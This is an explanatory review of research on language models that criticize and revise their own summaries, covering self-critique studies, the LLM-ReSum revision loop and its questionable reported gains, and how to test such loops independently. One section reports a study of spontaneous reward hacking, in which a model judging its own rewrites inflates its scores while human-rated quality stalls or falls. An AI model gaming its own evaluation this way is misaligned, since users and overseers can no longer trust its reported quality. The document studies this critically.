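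Kadavath and colleagues used trivia, missing-word, arithmetic, math and programming problems, all with answers that a computer can check. A summary makes several statements, and its writer also has to choose what to leave out. A researcher could adapt the method by asking the model whether the source supports each statement, but this wouldn't reveal omissions.

Another of their experiments suggests that a source can at least affect a model's confidence. They trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. It gave itself an 18% chance when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, and a 78% chance when the prompt also included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. But it is easier for a model to recognize that a text contains the answer than to notice that it has misread the text.

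### Criticizing a summary

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to summarize one aspect of a passage and to criticize such summaries. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

To test whether such criticisms help people, they asked labelers to list as many faults in a summary as they could. Some labelers also saw eight criticisms by the model, which they could adopt or edit. These labelers listed about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. Labelers without help found a fault in 54% of the model-written summaries, and labelers with help found one in 78%. Labelers with help also rated these summaries lower on average, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

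A longer list could simply contain more nitpicking, and the largest increase was in minor faults. Saunders and colleagues therefore included summaries in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without the model's criticisms and 45% of the time with them. The people who wrote these summaries judged about the same share of the labelers' criticisms to be valid in both conditions, 73% and 71%. This is good evidence that the model's criticisms help, although labelers still missed the hidden flaw more than half the time.

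The researchers also tested whether a model can state the flaws it notices. They had it write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw. In the second, the model described a flaw in each summary and people judged how serious it was. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries, so the estimates must have reflected something the written criticisms left out. The gap between the two methods was about the same for small and large models, but it didn't appear in every task. The researchers suspect the estimates may partly reflect writing style rather than specific flaws.

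The larger models could use their own criticisms to improve their summaries, but they also improved them when asked to rewrite without any criticism. Revising with criticism gave better results than rewriting without it only if the model wrote several criticisms and used the one it considered most helpful. Even then, the revised summary was only about as good as one chosen by writing eight new summaries and keeping the one the model thought least likely to contain a flaw. An improvement over the first draft is therefore weak evidence that the feedback was useful, since extra attempts alone can produce one.

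### A loop that revises until the score is high enough

*LLM-ReSum* combines scoring, criticism and rewriting in a loop that requires no additional training:

1. The model writes a summary of the source.
2. It rates the summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and explains each rating in a sentence or two.
3. If every score is at least 4, the program returns the summary.
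4. Otherwise, the program gives the model the explanations for the low scores, along with the source and the summary, and asks for a better version.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, with a limit of three rounds. If no version passes, it returns the one whose lowest score is highest.

Suppose an article reports that a court rejected a company's appeal on Monday, that the company must pay a $2 million fine and that it may take the case further. The table shows one summary of the article through two rounds of revision, with invented scores.

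| Version | Clarity | Accuracy | Coverage | Overall | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court accepted the company's appeal on Monday. | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The court rejected the company's appeal on Monday. The company will take the case further. | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The court rejected the company's appeal on Monday. It must pay a $2 million fine and may take the case further. | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

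After scoring the draft summary, the model explains that the draft misstates the verdict, since the court rejected the appeal, and omits what happens next. The revised summary corrects the verdict but changes "may" to "will" and still omits the fine. After another round of feedback, the summary passes, although its clarity score has dropped because "It" could refer to the court.

Using the lowest score keeps good writing from making up for a serious error. If no version passed, a summary with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 would beat one with 5, 5, 5 and 2, even though the second has a higher average.

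Two details of the design are odd. In the published algorithm, the program never scores the third rewrite, so it can't return that version. The rewriting prompt also gives the model the pass mark, telling it to make sure the new version scores at least 4 on everything.

### What the reported gains measure

*LLM-ReSum* reports gains of up to 33% in accuracy and 39% in coverage for low-quality summaries (those that initially scored below 4). The table shows the average scores before and after revision.

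| Source | Accuracy: low-quality | Coverage: low-quality | Accuracy: all | Coverage: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 3.20 → 4.25 | 3.30 → 4.20 | 4.49 → 4.51 | 4.14 → 4.16 |
| *Daily Mail* | 3.83 → 4.17 | 3.00 → 4.17 | 4.52 → 4.52 | 4.22 → 4.23 |
| Scientific papers | 4.00 → 4.50 | 4.00 → 4.50 | 4.72 → 4.72 | 4.41 → 4.41 |
| Medical papers | 3.00 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 4.00 | 4.59 → 4.59 | 4.22 → 4.22 |
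| Patents | 3.00 → 4.00 | 3.67 → 4.00 | 4.09 → 4.10 | 4.07 → 4.07 |

The 39% is the rise in scores from 3.00 to 4.17 for the *Daily Mail*. The human evaluators only compared pairs of summaries, so the scores apparently came from the language model itself. The loop keeps rewriting until every score reaches 4, so its stopping rule favors an increase from below 4 to at least 4. The scores could rise this way even if readers saw no improvement.

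Across all summaries, no average rose by more than 0.5%. If the loop did not change the summaries that passed, at most about 2% of the CNN summaries and less than 1% of the others were in the low-quality group.

The human evaluation is better evidence. For 90 documents, evaluators compared the first draft with the revised version, without knowing which was which. They preferred the revision in 97% of cases for coverage, 89% for overall quality, 62% for accuracy and 46% for clarity. They could call the two equal, so the 46% doesn't mean that they usually found the first draft clearer. The revisions evidently added content that the evaluators wanted. They may also have been longer, and people tend to favor longer summaries.

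However, the 89% is hard to reconcile with the scores. The researchers chose the 90 documents at random, so if the loop revises only one or two summaries in a hundred, nearly all the pairs should have been identical, and evaluators could not have preferred the revision in 89% of them. The evaluators may have seen weaker first drafts, or the researchers may have forced the model to revise good ones, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also gives the number of evaluators as three in one place and 29 in another.

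### How well the scores agree with people

A loop in which a language model scores and revises its own summaries depends on accurate scores. *LLM-ReSum* therefore compared 14 automatic metrics and several LLM judges with human ratings from seven datasets, and concluded that word-overlap metrics fail to match human judgment.

That conclusion doesn't apply to ROUGE as researchers normally use it. The paper doesn't state what the summaries were compared with, but it was almost certainly the source rather than a reference summary. It describes its evaluation as reference-free and attributes some systems' high ROUGE scores on patents to copying from the source. In an earlier study by the same group, *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) warned that overlap metrics may not suit comparisons between a summary and its source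 because the two differ so much in length.

The sources here are 6 to 28 times as long as the summaries. BLEU penalizes a text for being shorter than the one it is compared with, so its scores must have been close to zero and depended mostly on length. This could explain its correlation of −0.61 with accuracy on scientific papers. QAEval normally takes its questions from a reference. Two of its three scores had a correlation of exactly 0 on nearly every dataset, which suggests that the software gave every summary the same score.

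The comparison is more informative about methods designed to check a summary against its source. The table shows how well scores correlate with human judgments of accuracy, measured by Kendall's tau. SummaC is an entailment metric, and the last column gives the results for a majority vote of three LLM judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Dataset | ROUGE-1 | SummaC | Three LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
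| SummEval (news) | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| QAGS (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| QAGS (XSum) | −0.08 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| TLDR (Reddit posts) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Scientific papers | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Government reports | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Patents | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The judges did best on news. On scientific papers, SummaC was clearly better. For coverage of government reports, which the table doesn't show, SummaC scored 0.58 and the judges' vote scored 0. The patent results are the least reliable because they match those in the 2024 study, which are based on only five systems. Nguyen and colleagues found that ROUGE-1's 0.80 was not statistically significant.

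The paper attributes the judges' poor results to the length of the scientific papers and government reports, which it gives as about 27,000 words. That figure is probably a count of characters. The same table lists XSum's single-sentence summaries at an average of 105 words. It also lists patents at nearly 10,000 words, but the 2024 study found that most of them had between 750 and 2,500. The long documents are therefore more like 4,500 words, so these small judges failed on much shorter texts than the paper suggests.

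### When the score rises and the quality doesn't

A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary summaries can become unreliable when a summarizer is optimized for its scores. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained a summarizer heavily to score well on a reward model. A revision loop also searches for high-scoring text, though without changing the model, and the writer and the judge may miss the same problems.

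In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this on essay editing, not summarization. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a model scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. After five rounds, people with a background in the humanities scored all the versions using the same criteria. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

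With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The human scores kept rising along with the judge's only for grammar and punctuation. People thought the essays' depth, detail and style either did not improve after the first round or got worse.

Pan and colleagues identified three conditions in which the gap was smaller:

- **A stronger model.** GPT-4 also scored its essays higher than people did, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.
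- **Different histories.** The researchers showed the writer and the judge either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the gap was clear, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, it was no longer statistically significant.
- **No history for the judge.** Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and gave no feedback, stayed close to the human scores.

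The researchers suggest that the writer and the judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. The copy without any history was also the same model, so that can't be the whole explanation, and seeing the earlier feedback and revisions seems to matter too. If the judge's earlier feedback called for more vivid detail, it may give a higher score because the writer added some, even if the essay is no better.

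This is somewhat reassuring about *LLM-ReSum*, whose scoring prompt contains only the source and the current summary. A summary's accuracy is also easier to check than an essay's style, because it can be compared with the source. But *LLM-ReSum* gives the writer the pass mark and selects the version with the best scores, and both could inflate the scores. Pan and colleagues did not test different models as writer and judge, and both of their models are now obsolete.

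### Revision loops tested on summaries

Newer studies of summaries suggest that revision often improves one quality while worsening another. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) used GPT-4.1 to compare a plain request for a summary with eight more elaborate methods on eight datasets. In one method, the model evaluated and revised its draft in a loop. In another, it wrote several drafts and chose the best.

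Choosing among drafts and revising a draft scored highest on ROUGE and BERTScore when the prompt contained no example summaries. Choosing did better on short texts, including CNN/Daily Mail, and revising did better on long ones. With two examples in the prompt, the plain request beat both. Methods with higher BERTScores tended to be less faithful to the source according to AlignScore, an automatic metric, but the plain request did well on both measures.

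Higher ROUGE and BERTScore values are weak evidence of better quality. Part of the trade-off comes from three other models in the comparison, whose summaries were more faithful but less similar to the references. The LLM judge overestimated faithfulness compared with people, so a revision loop that relies on such a judge may stop while the summary still contains errors.

In their 2024 study, Nguyen and colleagues tried an early version of a feedback loop on 30 patents. Average scores rose from 4.17 to 4.50 for clarity and from 3.57 to 3.83 for coverage, but fell from 3.90 to 3.83 for accuracy and from 3.97 to 3.93 for overall quality. A language model also appears to have assigned these scores, and the two decreases are small enough that they could be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits the human evaluation of *LLM-ReSum*, where the revisions' advantage was much larger for coverage than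 for accuracy.

In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) explain how improving one quality of a summary can harm another. Suppose a model is told that the sentence "The company must pay a $3 million fine" is wrong. It can correct the number or delete the sentence. Both make the summary accurate, but deleting the sentence loses an important fact. The feedback may also be mistaken, and a model that follows it can spoil a correct sentence. To reduce these problems, they trained a small model to consider feedback on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness together, and to check whether the feedback was right before acting on it.

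Nobody has established how many rounds of revision are best. *LongSumEval* (2026), which bases its feedback on questions and answers that a person can inspect, studied only the first few rounds and left the question of when to stop to future work.

### What an independent check would need

To test whether a revision loop improves summaries, researchers need judges who took no part in the loop. A news site testing a loop on 100 articles, for example, should save every version of each summary, including drafts that pass immediately. People should then compare the versions with the article, in random order and without knowing which came first, and judge accuracy and coverage separately. The site should also compare the versions' lengths.

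The site also needs a control that makes the same number of model calls without any written feedback. If the loop calls the model seven times, the control could use seven calls to write several new drafts and choose one. If readers like the control just as much, the feedback isn't helping. With 100 articles, readers would have to prefer the revision at least 60% of the time, excluding ties, for the site to be fairly sure the difference wasn't due to chance.

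The site could also insert errors into some accurate summaries and leave others unchanged, then count how many errors the loop corrects and how many correct statements it makes wrong.

A different company's model could do some of this checking, as long as it sees none of the loop's scores or feedback and people check a sample of its judgments. One reason to use a different model is that a model may rate its own summaries too favorably, although not all models do. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the one model that both wrote and judged summaries rated its own no more favorably than the other judges did.

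The site should look at the results for each round separately. If readers prefer the first revision to the original but see no improvement after that, the loop should stop after one revision, even if the model's own score is still rising.
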